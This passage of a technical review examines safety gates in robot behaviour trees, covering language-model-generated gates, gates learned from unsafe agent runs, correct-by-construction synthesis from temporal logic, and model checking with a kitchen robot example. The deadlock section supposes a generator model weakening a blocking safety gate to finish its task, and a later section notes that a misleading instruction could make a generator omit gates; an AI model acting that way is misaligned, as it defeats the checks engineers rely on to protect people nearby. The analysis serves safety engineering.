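The limit on how far one tick can change the state has to hold for every command the model might choose. If the model sets `max_speed` to 2 m/s, the gate would need to trigger at 6.06 m, so the motor controller has to enforce the speed limit whatever the tree requests. An action that takes a full second to return from its tick delays the next check, and the gap can shrink by 2.1 m in that second. The task also mustn't change the values the guard reads, but a generated action can overwrite `min_distance` if it is on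 the blackboard. No branch outside the sequence may move the base. A program therefore has to control the root of the tree and let the model write only what goes under the guard.

*Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) uses a similar layout for an autonomous underwater vehicle. Safety checks have the highest priority, so every tick passes through them before reaching any other task. Engineers can add or remove subtrees without changing the overall structure.

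A guard at the root can be too broad. If PersonClear guarded the whole kitchen task, the robot couldn't pick up the pan while someone stood at the hob, even though the constraint allows it. A gate around each driving action avoids this, but somebody has to find every driving action.

### DS-GBT: gates written by a language model

In *DS-GBT*, Chian and Zhai (2026) have a language model place the gates as it writes the tree. One of the system's three parts, a rule parser, turns safety requirements in plain English into a set of rules φ₁, …, φₙ, each of which is true or false in the current state s. One rule might be that the speed is below the limit, and another that the nearest obstacle is far enough away. The parser also produces a risk map, which labels situations with their dangers, such as "pedestrian-dense area".

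The generator is a language model that receives the goal, the current observations, the rules, the risk map and a history of earlier attempts. It writes a tree with gates at what Chian and Zhai call critical decision points, such as starting to move or changing speed. For each protected node N, it selects the relevant rules F_N and joins them into a gate:

G_N(s) = φ(s) for every φ in F_N, joined by "and".

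The risk map steers the model towards safer branches, for example slower driving where there are many pedestrians.

The executor evaluates a node's gate before running it. If the gate is false, the executor slows down or holds its position, runs a recovery subtree, or requests a new tree from the generator. It also checks for deviations from the expected behaviour and for deadlocks, in which a gate keeps failing and no recovery is available, and it reports both to the generator.

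Chian and Zhai tested the system in their own city simulator, where agents delivered packages in 200 scenarios with traffic, roadworks and pedestrians stepping into the road.

| Method | Tasks completed | Safety violations | Model calls per task | Delay per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 32.8% | 6.2% | 15.3 | 250 ms |
| With an external guard agent | 69.5% | 1.7% | 22.1 | 480 ms |
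| With a fixed gated tree | 73.2% | 0.9% | 10.5 | 80 ms |
| With generated trees, no gates | 67.1% | 2.3% | 18.7 | 320 ms |
| DS-GBT | 75.8% | 0.4% | 16.8 | 180 ms |

DS-GBT's violation rate rose to 2.1% without gates and to 1.2% without the risk map. In the most disrupted scenarios, with more sudden obstacles, heavier traffic and sensor noise, the full DS-GBT had a violation rate of 1.1%, compared with 3.2% for the fixed tree and 4.5% for generated trees without gates.

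These figures are weak evidence. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and the tests took place only in simulation. Chian and Zhai don't name the language model or give the number of runs or any margins of error. If the percentages are shares of the 200 scenarios, 0.4% is less than one scenario and 0.9% is less than two, so the lead over the fixed tree could be chance. The violation rate was also lower when the model wrote gates that the executor ignored (1.5%) than when the trees had no gates (2.1%), which is hard to explain. Ignored gates can't block an action, so the difference comes either from chance or from some other effect, such as the model planning more carefully when it has to write gates.

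When the executor evaluates G_N(s), it shows only that the selected rules hold at that moment. It doesn't show that the model selected the right rules, that every dangerous action has a gate, or that the rules will still hold at the next tick. Chian and Zhai call the resulting behaviour intrinsically safe, but this check doesn't prove that the tree is safe, and they leave formal verification to future work. Each rule also concerns a single state, so it can't express an ordering requirement unless the state records what has already happened.

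### Traversal-as-Policy: gates learned from accidents

The fixed tree in that comparison imitates the system in *Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which controls software agents that edit code and use websites, rather than robots. Unlike the nodes in the trees described so far, each node in its "gated behaviour tree" is a short series of tool calls that worked in an earlier task, such as opening the file that a failing test refers to. A language model proposes the next step, and a program matches the proposal to one of the current node's children.

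The gates come from records of unsafe runs. A program replays each run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and cuts it down to the shortest series of actions that still causes the violation. It also records details of those actions such as file paths and network addresses. A language model then drafts a gate as a small piece of Python that must reject every recorded unsafe case. The program accepts the draft only if it also rejects at most 1% of harmless cases for a global gate, which applies everywhere, or 2% for a local gate, which applies at one node.

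Later updates may not readmit a recorded unsafe case that a gate has rejected. New nodes inherit the gates of their parents, and changes to the tree can't remove or weaken a gate. In an audit of 18,400 recorded unsafe cases, none became permitted again. The gates read the system's actual state instead of the model's account of it, so a misleading prompt can't change their inputs. (Some global gates pass the content of an action to a separate safety model, which can of course be wrong.)

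Li and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 812 web tasks from WebArena.

| System | Programming tasks with violations | Programming success | Web tasks with violations | Web success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 14 | 34.6% | 28 | 19.7% |
| Global gates | 4 | 38.8% | 7 | 19.3% |
| Global gates and tree | 2 | 72.0% | 3 | 64.7% |
| Global gates, tree and local gates | 1 | 73.6% | 2 | 66.9% |

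Most of the safety gain came from the global gates, which would work without a tree. The local gates prevented one further violation in each set of tasks, too few to show that they help. The tree's clearest benefit was to task success. The violation counts may be too low, because the researchers ran each task three times and took the majority result, so a violation in only one run wouldn't count.

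Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gates use only the recorded details and the last few risky actions, so the gates can miss a hazard that depends on anything else. The sandbox's monitors also define what counts as a violation, so neither the gates nor the scores reflect a danger that the monitors don't detect.

The larger difficulty for a kitchen robot is that each gate is added only after an accident, and a burn, unlike a file deleted in a sandbox, cannot be undone. A developer could collect accidents in simulation, but the gates would then cover only those the simulator can produce. Hazard analysis can supply PersonClear before the robot has hurt anyone.

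### Built-in gates and external guards

Safety gates inside the tree can save time when the alternative is a slow external guard that checks each proposed action. In Chian and Zhai's simulator, an external guard that used a language model raised the delay per decision to 480 ms, compared with 180 ms for DS-GBT. At a closing speed of 2.1 m/s, the extra 0.3 s would add 0.63 m to the kitchen margin. An external guard that only compares a distance with a threshold would add almost no delay, so gates inside the tree would have little speed advantage over it.

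A stronger argument is that a gate in the tree can have an alternative beside it. A guard that only vetoes actions leaves the robot with nothing to do, and in Li and colleagues' web tasks, global gates cut violations by three quarters without improving success. When the agent gets stuck, their full system searches for another route to the goal, preferring lower-risk steps, and every step must still pass the gates. On the programming tasks, this search recovered 42 of the 67 stuck runs. A model checker also examines a built-in gate as part of the tree, so engineers can verify the gate and the task together.

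The main advantage of an external guard is that it does not depend on the generator. If a misleading instruction causes the generator to write a tree without gates, a guard outside the tree still works. One such guard is a shield, which replaces unsafe commands during execution. Li and colleagues use both built-in and external protection, and their global gates check every risky action even when the agent leaves the tree.

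### Missing, conflicting and blocking gates

A model that writes safety gates can also omit them. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reports that language models often violate constraints when they write a whole tree in one step, because they have to handle every part of a large task at once. That paper is about travel planning, but Sathi and Tiwari found the same weakness in robot trees, where one model left out half of the required guards.

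A misplaced gate is harder to notice than a missing one. In Sequence(PersonClear, PickPan, DriveToTable), the check comes before the grasp, and someone may walk up while the gripper closes. Mistakes are also likely in recovery branches. A model might protect DriveToTable and then add an unprotected ReturnToHob for when the table is full.

Gates can also conflict. Suppose the kitchen tree begins with two guards, one that stops the robot near people and one that sends it to the charger when the battery is low. If someone stands beside the robot for an hour, the first guard keeps it still while the battery runs down. Colledanchise and Ögren's result guarantees only the first guard's protection, because that guard can interrupt the second at any tick. The engineer has to decide which hazard matters more and put its guard first. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* reviews a way to handle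 conflicting objectives with control barrier functions, which limit a robot's commands so that it stays within a safe set of states.

Even when gates don't conflict, their false rejections accumulate. If ten gates on the same action each wrongly rejected 2% of harmless situations, and their errors were independent, together they would block the action in about 18% of those situations.

A gate can also block the task for ever. People sit at tables, so a robot that must stay 1.635 m away from everyone may never deliver the pan. A second, slower option helps:

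ReactiveFallback(ReactiveSequence(PersonClear(1.64 m), DriveToTable(0.5 m/s)), ReactiveSequence(PersonClear(0.84 m), DriveToTable(0.1 m/s)), Stop)

The robot now slows down near people and stops only when someone is within 0.84 m. However slowly the robot drives, the gate has to trigger at 0.66 m or more, because a person covers 0.16 m in one tick. If the only free place at the table is less than 0.66 m from someone, the robot has to ask them to move.

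A system can weaken a gate when it responds to a blocked task. When DS-GBT detects a deadlock, the generator may change the gate's conditions as well as the rest of the tree. If the model is told that PersonClear is blocking the delivery, it could remove the block by reducing the required distance to 0.1 m. Li and colleagues' rule against weakening gates prevents this, but it also keeps a gate that is too strict in place until a person changes it.

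### Gates inserted by a model or by a program

A fixed program can insert the gates instead. An engineer marks each skill with its effects, such as "moves the base", and lists the constraints for each effect. The program then visits every leaf of the generated tree and replaces each marked action A with

ReactiveSequence(ReactiveFallback(constraints for A, Stop), A)

The program visits every leaf, so every marked action gets a gate, whatever the model wrote. ReturnToHob gets the same protection as DriveToTable, and so does a driving action that the model adds after a deadlock. If the model has already written a gate for an action, that action has two.

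| | Model inserts the gates | Program inserts the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gate | possible in any tree | only if the engineer failed to mark a skill |
| Fit to the situation | can choose a different alternative for each scene | the same gate every time, unless the list of constraints includes exceptions |
| Effect of a mistake | usually limited to one tree | repeated in every tree |
| What engineers have to check | every generated tree | the program and its list, once |

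The program's main weakness is that it inserts gates without regard to the task. The gates would stop a robot whether its gripper is empty or holding a hot pan, unless the engineer writes the constraint as Fallback(GripperEmpty, PersonClear). A gate can also disable useful behaviour that the model wrote. Suppose the tree contains Fallback(DriveToTable, AskForHelp), so that the robot asks for help when it can't get through. The inserted gate returns running while a person is in the way, so the fallback never reaches AskForHelp. If Stop returned failure after, say, 30 seconds, the robot would ask for help.

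None of these studies compares the two methods on the same tasks. DS-GBT leaves both the position and the content of the gates to the model. In Li and colleagues' method, a program decides where the gates go, a language model drafts the conditions, and the program tests each draft before installing it. A kitchen system could divide the work differently. A program would insert PersonClear before every driving action, and the model would choose, from a short list that engineers have already checked, what the robot does while it waits.

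## Synthesising trees that satisfy a specification by construction

A program that inserts gates still has to work with whatever tree the language model wrote. An algorithm can instead build the whole tree from a description of the robot's skills, so that the language model supplies at most the goal, the constraints or a missing fact about the kitchen. If the algorithm has been proved correct, every tree it outputs is correct by construction.

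### Backward chaining

In *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees*, Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren (2016) build trees by backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works back to something the robot can already do. An engineer first describes each skill by its preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and its postconditions, which hold once it has succeeded.

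| Skill | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| PlacePan | PanHeld, AtTable | PanOnTable |
| PickPan | AtHob, GripperEmpty | PanHeld |
| DriveToTable | HobOff | AtTable |
| TurnOffHob | AtHob, GripperEmpty | HobOff |
| PutPanBack | AtHob, PanHeld | GripperEmpty |

The tree starts as a sequence of the conditions the robot must satisfy, with the safety constraint first. Every node in this method is reactive, so "Sequence" and "Fallback" here mean the reactive versions.

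Sequence(Fallback(PersonClear, Stop), PanOnTable)

With nobody near and the pan on the hob, the first child succeeds and PanOnTable fails. The algorithm looks for a skill with PanOnTable among its postconditions and finds PlacePan. It replaces the failed condition with a fallback that tests the condition first and otherwise runs the skill after its preconditions:

Fallback(PanOnTable, Sequence(PanHeld, AtTable, PlacePan))

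At the next tick, PanHeld fails. In the second round, the algorithm expands it in the same way, using PickPan:

```
Sequence(
  Fallback(PersonClear, Stop),
  Fallback(
    PanOnTable,
    Sequence(
      Fallback(PanHeld, Sequence(AtHob, GripperEmpty, PickPan)),
      AtTable,
      PlacePan)))
```

The robot is at the hob with an empty gripper, so this tree has it pick up the pan. AtTable then fails, so a third round adds DriveToTable.

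The conditions replace the memory used in the earlier kitchen tree. Once PanHeld succeeds, the tree skips PickPan. If someone else puts the pan on the table, PanOnTable succeeds and the robot has nothing left to do. If several skills achieve the same condition, the fallback contains all of them. In an experiment that Colledanchise and Ögren describe, the gripper on a robot's main arm broke and dropped a cube. The robot tried that arm again, failed, and then moved so that its second arm could reach the cube.

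The safety check at the root covers every skill the algorithm adds later, including PickPan, which doesn't need it. The engineer can instead list PersonClear as a precondition of each driving skill, and the algorithm then copies it in front of every driving action.

### When one skill undoes another

The third round adds Fallback(AtTable, Sequence(HobOff, DriveToTable)). The hob is still lit, so HobOff fails and the algorithm adds TurnOffHob, which needs an empty gripper. The robot can empty its gripper only by putting the pan back, which undoes PanHeld. At the next tick the robot picks up the pan again, and it keeps picking it up and putting it back forever.

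To prevent such loops, the algorithm compares the preconditions of each new skill with the effects of the skills that run before it. If they conflict, it moves the new subtree left until the conflict disappears, so that the tree ticks it earlier. In the kitchen example, the HobOff subtree ends up to the left of the PanHeld subtree. The robot puts the pan back once, turns off the hob, picks up the pan and leaves.

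Colledanchise and colleagues assume that an order without conflicts exists. Their published algorithm also has no rule against moving a subtree to the left of the safety check, where the check would no longer protect it. An engineer who uses the method for safety therefore has to keep the check leftmost.

They tested the method in simulation, with a mobile robot that carried a cube past obstacles and a two-armed robot that assembled a phone. The tree grew a subtree to remove a new obstacle that another robot put in the way, and skipped the removal when another robot had already taken an obstacle away. Backward chaining gets this flexibility by responding to changes after they happen, so it doesn't predict what a person might do next.

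### Safe expansion from verified skills

The preconditions and postconditions also don't describe what happens while a skill is running. *Automatic Safe Behaviour Tree Synthesis for Autonomous Agents* (Tadewos, Shamgah and Karimoddini, 2019) addresses this with differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine discrete steps with continuous motion. The formula φ → [α]φ means that if φ holds at the start, it still holds after every run of the program α. An engineer proves such a formula for each skill, with that skill's safety condition as φ.

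The algorithm then chains backwards as before, but accepts a skill only if the state it ends in satisfies the safety condition of the skill that follows it. For example, if the proof for DriveToTable assumes that the arm is folded in, the algorithm rejects a version of PickPan that ends with the arm stretched out over the hob and searches for one that also draws the pan in.

To extend the proofs from single skills to the tree, Tadewos and colleagues translate a sequence into "α, then β" and a fallback into "either α or β". They argue that the second translation covers everything a fallback can do. It seems to miss the case where a skill runs for a while and fails, and the next child starts from wherever the robot stopped. The proof therefore also requires every skill to leave the robot in a safe state when it fails.

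Tadewos and colleagues prove that a tree built this way respects the safety requirement if each skill starts in its safe region. They also show that the algorithm finds a tree that reaches the goal in finite time if every precondition has a skill that achieves it and passes the test. Their example robot searches for an object and delivers it. For driving, they rely on an existing proof that the robot can always stop before it hits an obstacle. They assume that picking up and delivering the object need no proof, which would be a poor assumption for a robot that lowers a hot pan beside a child. They don't test the method on a robot.

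The test between skills works for facts that the robot controls. PickPan can end with the arm folded in, but it can't guarantee that nobody will be standing nearby when DriveToTable starts.

### Winning sets

Synthesis from temporal logic accounts for people by treating the task as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the robot chooses an action and the environment determines which of the action's possible outcomes occurs. The algorithm computes the winning set, the states from which the robot can satisfy the specification whatever the environment does.

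The main operation is the controllable predecessor. For a set of states W,

CPre(W) = {s : there is an action a such that every state that a can lead to from s is in W}.

For an invariant, the algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy it. It deletes every state outside the set's controllable predecessor, then repeats this with the smaller set until nothing changes. The final set is called a fixed point.

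In a small example model of the kitchen, the distance to the nearest person is near (within 0.5 m), close, medium or far, and the robot is stopped, slow or fast. In each step, the robot changes its speed by at most one level, and then the distance changes by at most one band. The invariant rules out the two of the 12 states in which the robot is slow or fast while a person is near.

The first pass also deletes the state in which the person is close and the robot is fast, because the robot can brake only to slow in one step, and by then the person may be near. The second pass deletes nothing, so the winning set is the nine remaining states.

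| Distance | Stopped | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | stay stopped | violation | violation |
| close | stay stopped | brake | lost |
| medium | stay stopped or speed up | brake or hold speed | brake |
| far | stay stopped or speed up | any action | brake or hold speed |

The table contains a safety margin that nobody had to calculate separately. The robot may not set off while a person is close, although the invariant only mentions near. The margin also grows with speed. An algorithm can turn the table into a tree, again with reactive nodes:

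Fallback(Sequence(NearOrClose, Brake), Sequence(Medium, DriveSlowly), DriveFast)

Colledanchise, Murray and Ögren (2017), in *Synthesis of correct-by-construction behavior trees*, combined behaviour trees with guarantees from LTL for this kind of adversarial environment. Their method takes a finite model of the robot, a description of what the environment may do, and a task written in LTL. It produces, in polynomial time, a tree guaranteed to carry out the task, and they illustrate it with three examples. Tadewos and colleagues point out that the method accepts only part of LTL.

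Neupane and Goodrich (2023), in *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas*, note that synthesis with a full guarantee can take too much computation. For a subset of LTL over finite runs, they guarantee only that whenever the tree succeeds, the run has satisfied the formula. Engineers can then use many kinds of planner for the action nodes. The weaker guarantee leaves a large safety gap, because it does not cover a run in which the robot hits someone and the tree then returns failure.

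### Synthesis with deadlines

LTL can't express a limit in seconds. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dong, Huang and Han, 2026) extends the approach to STL.

The method models the robot and its workspace as a timed transition system, which has finite sets of locations and actions, and clocks that measure the time since certain events. A clock can have infinitely many values, so the method groups them into zones. A location and a zone together form a node of the zone graph, such as "on the way to the table, between 0 and 4 seconds after setting off". The method adds a memory to each node that records which tasks are finished, which are active and how long each has been active. Timers stop just past their deadlines, which keeps the number of states finite.

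The specification can combine five types of formula, where p is something the robot can control and q is something it can't.

| Type | Formula | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G[l, u] p | The robot stays out of the play corner for the first minute. |
| Reachability | F[l, u] p | The pan is on the table within 120 s. |
| Response | G (q → F[l, u] p) | If a person comes near, the base is at rest within 0.5 s. |
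| Recurrence | G (q → G[0, a] F[0, b] p) | Once guests arrive, the robot visits the table at least every 10 minutes for an hour. |
| Persistence | G (q → F[0, a] G[0, b] p) | After a low-battery warning, the robot reaches its charger within 5 minutes and stays there for 30. |

The ordering rule "turn off the hob before leaving" uses "until" and fits none of these types directly. An engineer would have to add to the model a fact that records whether the hob was off when the robot left.

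The algorithm first calculates V, the shortest time the robot needs to reach each target from each node. A task can still succeed only if V is no more than the time left. If the table is 20 s from the hob and the deadline is 120 s, a robot still at the hob after 105 s cannot reach the table in time. The algorithm then computes a fixed point for each type of formula in turn, and the states that remain after every stage form the winning set.

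Each timed task gets its own subtree, which chooses the permitted action with the shortest remaining time to the target, or waits if waiting is safe. The tree enforces safety formulas without separate subtrees, by checking before every action or wait that the robot will stay in the winning set.

The proof assumes that the robot can always wait, that it can satisfy the specification from its starting state, that some action is always available, and that the environment can't block the robot for ever. The last assumption is too weak for deadlines, because someone who stands in the way for two minutes can make the robot miss a 120-second deadline without blocking it for ever. The model has to include delays of that length, and synthesis may then fail because no tree can guarantee the deadline.

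The published definition counts a state as winning for a response formula whenever the formula's trigger is absent. For the half-second rule in the table, that includes any state in which nobody is near, however fast the robot is driving. The check before each action covers only the next step, so if stopping takes several steps, the tree may have no permitted action. The proof shows that permitted actions keep the robot in the winning set, but not that a permitted action always exists. An engineer could fix this by adding a speed limit near people as a separate safety formula.

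### Computation and tests of the STL method

Let |V| be the number of nodes in the zone graph, |φ| the number of formulas and U the longest deadline in time units. The number of states with memory, |Ξ|, is at most of the order of

|V| · 2^|φ| · U^|φ|

and the time for the fixed points grows at worst with |φ| · |Ξ|² · |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. For a kitchen with 100 nodes, three formulas and deadlines of 120 units, the bound on |Ξ| is about 1.4 billion. Each further formula multiplies it by 240.

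The cases Dong and colleagues tested were much smaller than the bound suggests. In 30 simulated grid worlds with up to eight formulas, the winning set averaged fewer than 1,000 states in every test category. Synthesis took 1.78 s for a 10 × 10 grid and 25.02 s for a 35 × 35 grid.

On average, the robot satisfied every formula in 96% to 100% of trials, depending on the category. With the tightest deadline, 1.1 times the shortest travel time, the figure fell to 86%. A tree with a valid proof should succeed in every trial if the world matches its model, so in the failed trials either the simulation differed from the model or one of the assumptions was false. The trial counts are unclear, because the reported ten trials per scenario can't produce a rate of 86%.

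The physical test used a quadrotor in a 4 m × 8 m room. Its six formulas required it to:

- avoid obstacles at all times
- stay out of a danger zone between 55 and 75 s
- reach the north sensor within 30 s
- return to that sensor at least every 60 s during a shift of 105 s
- reach the south sensor within 35 s of each visit to the north one
- reach a valve within 35 s of a leak alarm and stay there for 10 s

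The drone satisfied all six formulas in a 192 s flight. When the researchers disturbed it during the valve task, the tree brought it back in time to complete the 10 seconds. This is encouraging, but it was one flight over a known map, and none of the formulas involved a person who could walk into the drone's path.

*Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (Matheu, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses a tree as the specification instead of the output. It translates the tree into constraints for an optimiser, which calculates the robot's commands. Its logic has a third truth value, Unknown, for runs that are still in progress. Ten seconds into a delivery, for example, "the pan is on the table within 120 s" is neither satisfied nor violated. The method is limited to robots whose motion follows linear equations.

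### Language models that supply the goal

None of these algorithms can read "take the pan to the table". Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Intent Understanding and Optimal Behavior Planning for Behavior Tree Generation*, give that part of the work to a language model, GPT-3.5. The model receives the lists of objects and conditions with a few examples, and writes the goal as a logical formula. For "clean the table and give me a cup of coffee or tea", the formula is

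¬Dirty(Table) ∧ (On(Coffee, Table) ∨ On(Tea, Table)).

A checker returns any invalid formula to the model with the errors marked. The planner then splits the goal at each "or" and chains backwards from each alternative, always expanding the condition with the lowest total cost so far. The resulting tree provably reaches the goal in finite time and at the lowest cost if the goal is reachable from the starting state.

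The planner guarantees that the tree satisfies the formula, but the formula may be wrong. On 100 instructions for a robot waiter, the model wrote the right goal for 90.7% of easy instructions, 82% of medium ones and 65% of hard ones. Nearly all the formulas were grammatical, so the planner could build a provably correct tree for the wrong task on about a third of the hard instructions.

The goals also describe only the final state, so the user's "don't drive while anyone is close" cannot be written as one. The closest version, PanOnTable ∧ PersonClear, only requires that nobody is near once the pan has arrived. An engineer has to add the constraint to the preconditions of the driving skills.

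In *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with GPT-4 and a better prompt, and got 100%, 100% and 97% of the goals right without any feedback. With the original prompt, GPT-4 scored 85.5% on the hard instructions, so most of the gain came from the newer model and the rest from the better prompt. One example in the original prompt translated "turn up the air conditioning" as raising the temperature, which led GPT-4 to reverse every instruction about the air conditioning. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but a planner still depends on the goal it receives.

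### Language models that extend the planner's knowledge

Styrud and colleagues also use the language model when an action fails. In one example, the planner built a tree to grasp a blue cube, but a red cube was on top of it. The model received the error message, a description of the scene and the list of possible preconditions, and returned the precondition that nothing may be on top of the blue cube. The system put this before the grasp, and the planner added the actions to remove the red cube. The change is permanent, so the robot can handle the same problem later without calling the model. The method found the missing preconditions in all ten test scenarios, in each of ten attempts.

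This helps the robot complete tasks, but it won't find most safety constraints, because the system queries the model only when an action fails. If the robot carries a hot pan past a child and reaches the table, DriveToTable has succeeded, so nothing prompts the model to suggest PersonClear. New preconditions also add new actions to the tree. If the robot has to clear a route, it may make extra journeys, which are only as safe as the preconditions of the skills involved. Styrud and colleagues include formal verification as an optional step before the robot runs the tree.

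### What the guarantee costs

The main advantage is that the algorithm can't omit a constraint the engineer has listed as a precondition, even in a recovery branch. A language model that writes the tree itself may leave out such constraints, as the missing guards in Sathi and Tiwari's trees showed.

This approach requires someone to describe the robot's world completely enough for the algorithm to use. Part of this work is manageable because a program can apply one description to many objects. In Chen, Cai and colleagues' café, six types of action and 80 objects gave 1,269 possible actions. It is harder to foresee everything the description needs to include. Styrud and colleagues say that supplying all the necessary knowledge takes substantial effort, and that some knowledge will always be missing.

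The number of states limits the methods that compute winning sets. Each yes-or-no fact doubles that number, so 20 such facts give over a million states. An engineer may have to leave out the dog, or merge several distances into one band, for the computation to finish. Backward chaining avoids listing every state, but its trees can still grow hard to manage. *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (2020) notes that highly reactive trees are usually big and complex, and that adding a skill means revising a large tree.

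For the kitchen, a reasonable compromise is to use each method where its model can stay small. The 12-state game could provide a verified driving skill that slows down and stops for people, and backward chaining could arrange that skill with the others. The language model would only have to turn the user's request into a goal, which the robot could read back to the user before starting.

Errors can still get through if the formula doesn't express what the user meant or the description of a skill is wrong. Suppose PlacePan rolls the base forward a few centimetres to reach the table, but the engineer described it as moving only the arm. The algorithm then won't put PersonClear in front of it, and the proof applies only to the robot as described. Similarly, if carrying a full pan can wet the floor and nobody listed that effect, the algorithm can't detect a conflict with a later skill that needs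 a dry floor.

An error can also enter after synthesis. If the program that exports the tree to BehaviorTree.CPP version 4 writes `Sequence` instead of `ReactiveSequence`, the robot stops checking for people while it drives. The algorithm's proof doesn't cover the exported file, so an engineer still has reason to check the tree that the robot will run.

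## Model checking a generated tree

A model checker can search every run of a finished behaviour tree, whether a synthesis algorithm, a language model or a person wrote it. The checker also needs a model of the robot's actions and surroundings, because the tag `<DriveToTable/>` does not specify that the wheels turn or that a person may walk up while the robot is moving.

### What the model checker needs

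Besides the tree, verification needs five inputs.

| Input | Kitchen example | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact node semantics | `Sequence` resumes at the running child in version 4 of BehaviorTree.CPP | the source code or documentation of the installed library |
| Variables with bounded ranges | *near* is true or false; the pan is on the hob, in the gripper or on the table | the generator can draft them, and an engineer checks that no relevant value is missing |
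| The effects of each skill | DriveToTable moves the base, and halting it stops the base | the generator can draft them from the skill descriptions, and the skill's developer confirms them with tests |
| A model of the environment | a person may arrive or leave between any two ticks | an engineer, using the hazard analysis |
| A specification | G ¬(near ∧ moving) | the generator can draft it, and a person reviews it |

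The environment model is the most dangerous one to leave to the generator. Suppose the language model that writes the tree also writes the environment model, and assumes that people stay where they are. Under that assumption the tree needs no reactive check, and the model checker finds no violation without one, because no run contains a person who walks up to the robot. For a safety property, an engineer who is unsure whether something can happen should allow it in the model, accepting possible false alarms to reduce the risk of a false proof.

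BehaVerify, the tool that found the flaw in the drone's battery checks, reads the tree, the environment and the specifications from one text file. Nodes can change blackboard variables during a tick, while environment variables change only between ticks. If an update lists several values, the model checker explores all of them, so the engineer can let *near* become true or false after every tick.

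Skill effects are easy to get wrong because a blackboard variable keeps its value until a node changes it. If DriveToTable sets *moving* to true and no node sets it to false, *moving* stays true after the gate closes, and the model checker reports a violation that wouldn't occur on the real robot. The engineer can have the Stop action set *moving* to false, or define *moving* as "DriveToTable ran in this tick and returned running". The second option assumes that the wheels stop whenever the tree halts the skill.

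Tools also differ on what halting means. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) provides two settings for a reactive sequence that fails while a child is still running. The tree can halt the child immediately or wait for it to finish. With the waiting setting, the kitchen robot would drive all the way to the table with a person beside it.

### Checking the kitchen tree by hand

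Suppose the gripper already holds the pan, and the tree has reached the gated part, which contains PersonClear and DriveToTable. What happens next depends only on whether a person is near and whether DriveToTable returned running at the previous tick, so there are four possible states at the start of a tick.

| Start of the tick | Sequence with memory | Reactive sequence |
|---|---|---|
| nobody near, not driving | the check succeeds and the base moves | the check succeeds and the base moves |
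| person near, not driving | the check fails and the base stays still | the check fails and the base stays still |
| nobody near, driving | DriveToTable resumes and the base moves | the check succeeds and the base moves |
| person near, driving | DriveToTable resumes and the base moves: **violation** | the check fails and the base stops |

For the sequence with memory, the last row shows the situation at tick 41 of the earlier run. The search reaches it in two ticks. The gate passes at the first tick, a person then arrives, and the robot resumes driving at the second. No shorter counterexample exists, because PersonClear always runs at the first tick.

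For the reactive sequence, no row ends with a person near and the base moving. The four rows cover every state of the model, so they confirm the earlier proof that the invariant holds at the end of every tick. Like that proof, this check assumes that only DriveToTable moves the base.

The invariant is still false for a moment between ticks. When a person arrives while the robot is driving, *near* becomes true, but *moving* remains true until the next tick halts the skill. In BehaVerify, an engineer has to choose which moment the formula refers to. The tool gives each variable numbered stages, where stage 0 is its value at the start of the tick and stage −1 is its final value in that tick. A formula about the end of the tick has to combine *near* at stage 0 with *moving* at stage −1. A formula that uses stage 0 for both describes the moment just after the person has moved, so the model checker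 rejects even the reactive tree.

The end-of-tick version of the formula shows whether the tree reacts correctly, and the other version shows the delay that the gate's safety margin has to cover. The results in the table apply to a base that stops within the tick. If braking takes several ticks, *moving* has to stay true for those ticks in the model, and the reactive tree then violates the invariant unless its gate triggers earlier.

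### How BehaVerify turns a tick into one transition

The simplest way to model a tree is to treat each visit to a node as a separate step. A single tick of a 100-node tree may then take more than 100 steps. In one example from Serbinowska and colleagues, two ticks of a five-node drone tree take 15 steps.

BehaVerify instead calculates the result of a whole tick in one transition, which its developers call fastforwarding. It describes each node with formulas that specify whether the node runs and what it returns. For the reactive kitchen gate, they are:

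- PersonClear runs at every tick in which the gate runs.
- PersonClear returns success if *near* is false, and failure otherwise.
- DriveToTable runs if PersonClear returned success.
- *moving* is true after the tick if DriveToTable ran and returned running.

In a sequence with memory, two of these formulas change. PersonClear runs only if DriveToTable was not running at the previous tick, and DriveToTable runs if it was running then or if PersonClear has just succeeded. The counterexample arises because DriveToTable can keep running without PersonClear being checked again.

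A variable that changes several times within a tick needs several stages, which could make the model much larger. Three stages with ten possible values each would have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. But if each change is fixed, such as adding 1, BehaVerify calculates the later stages from the first, so they add no states. Only a free choice within the tick, such as whether a skill succeeds, needs an extra variable.

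Merging the steps is sound because, under BehaVerify's definition of a tick, it can't hide anything that happens partway through. Each node runs at most once, in an order fixed by the tree, and returns immediately. The environment doesn't change until the tick ends. The state after the tick therefore depends only on the state before it and any choices made during it. BehaVerify keeps every such choice as a separate branch of the transition, so no outcome is lost.

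Serbinowska and colleagues conclude that the resulting model is bisimilar to the formal definition of the tree, meaning that each can match every step of the other. Both therefore satisfy the same temporal formulas. In their experiments, the merged and step-by-step encodings also agreed on every tree for which the step-by-step encoding finished in time. The argument assumes that the environment does not change during a tick, which is only approximately true for a real robot.

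Merging the steps affects how engineers write rules about order. The formula ¬moving U off is true if the base starts to move in the same tick as the hob turns off, even if the tree starts the base first. In 2024, Serbinowska and colleagues recommended a stricter operator for such cases, strong release, which requires the base to stay still up to and including the tick in which the hob turns off.

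### Speed, and what the benchmark measures

Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two encodings on artificial trees of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes per check. They checked one property in LTL and one in computation tree logic (CTL), a related logic for branching futures.

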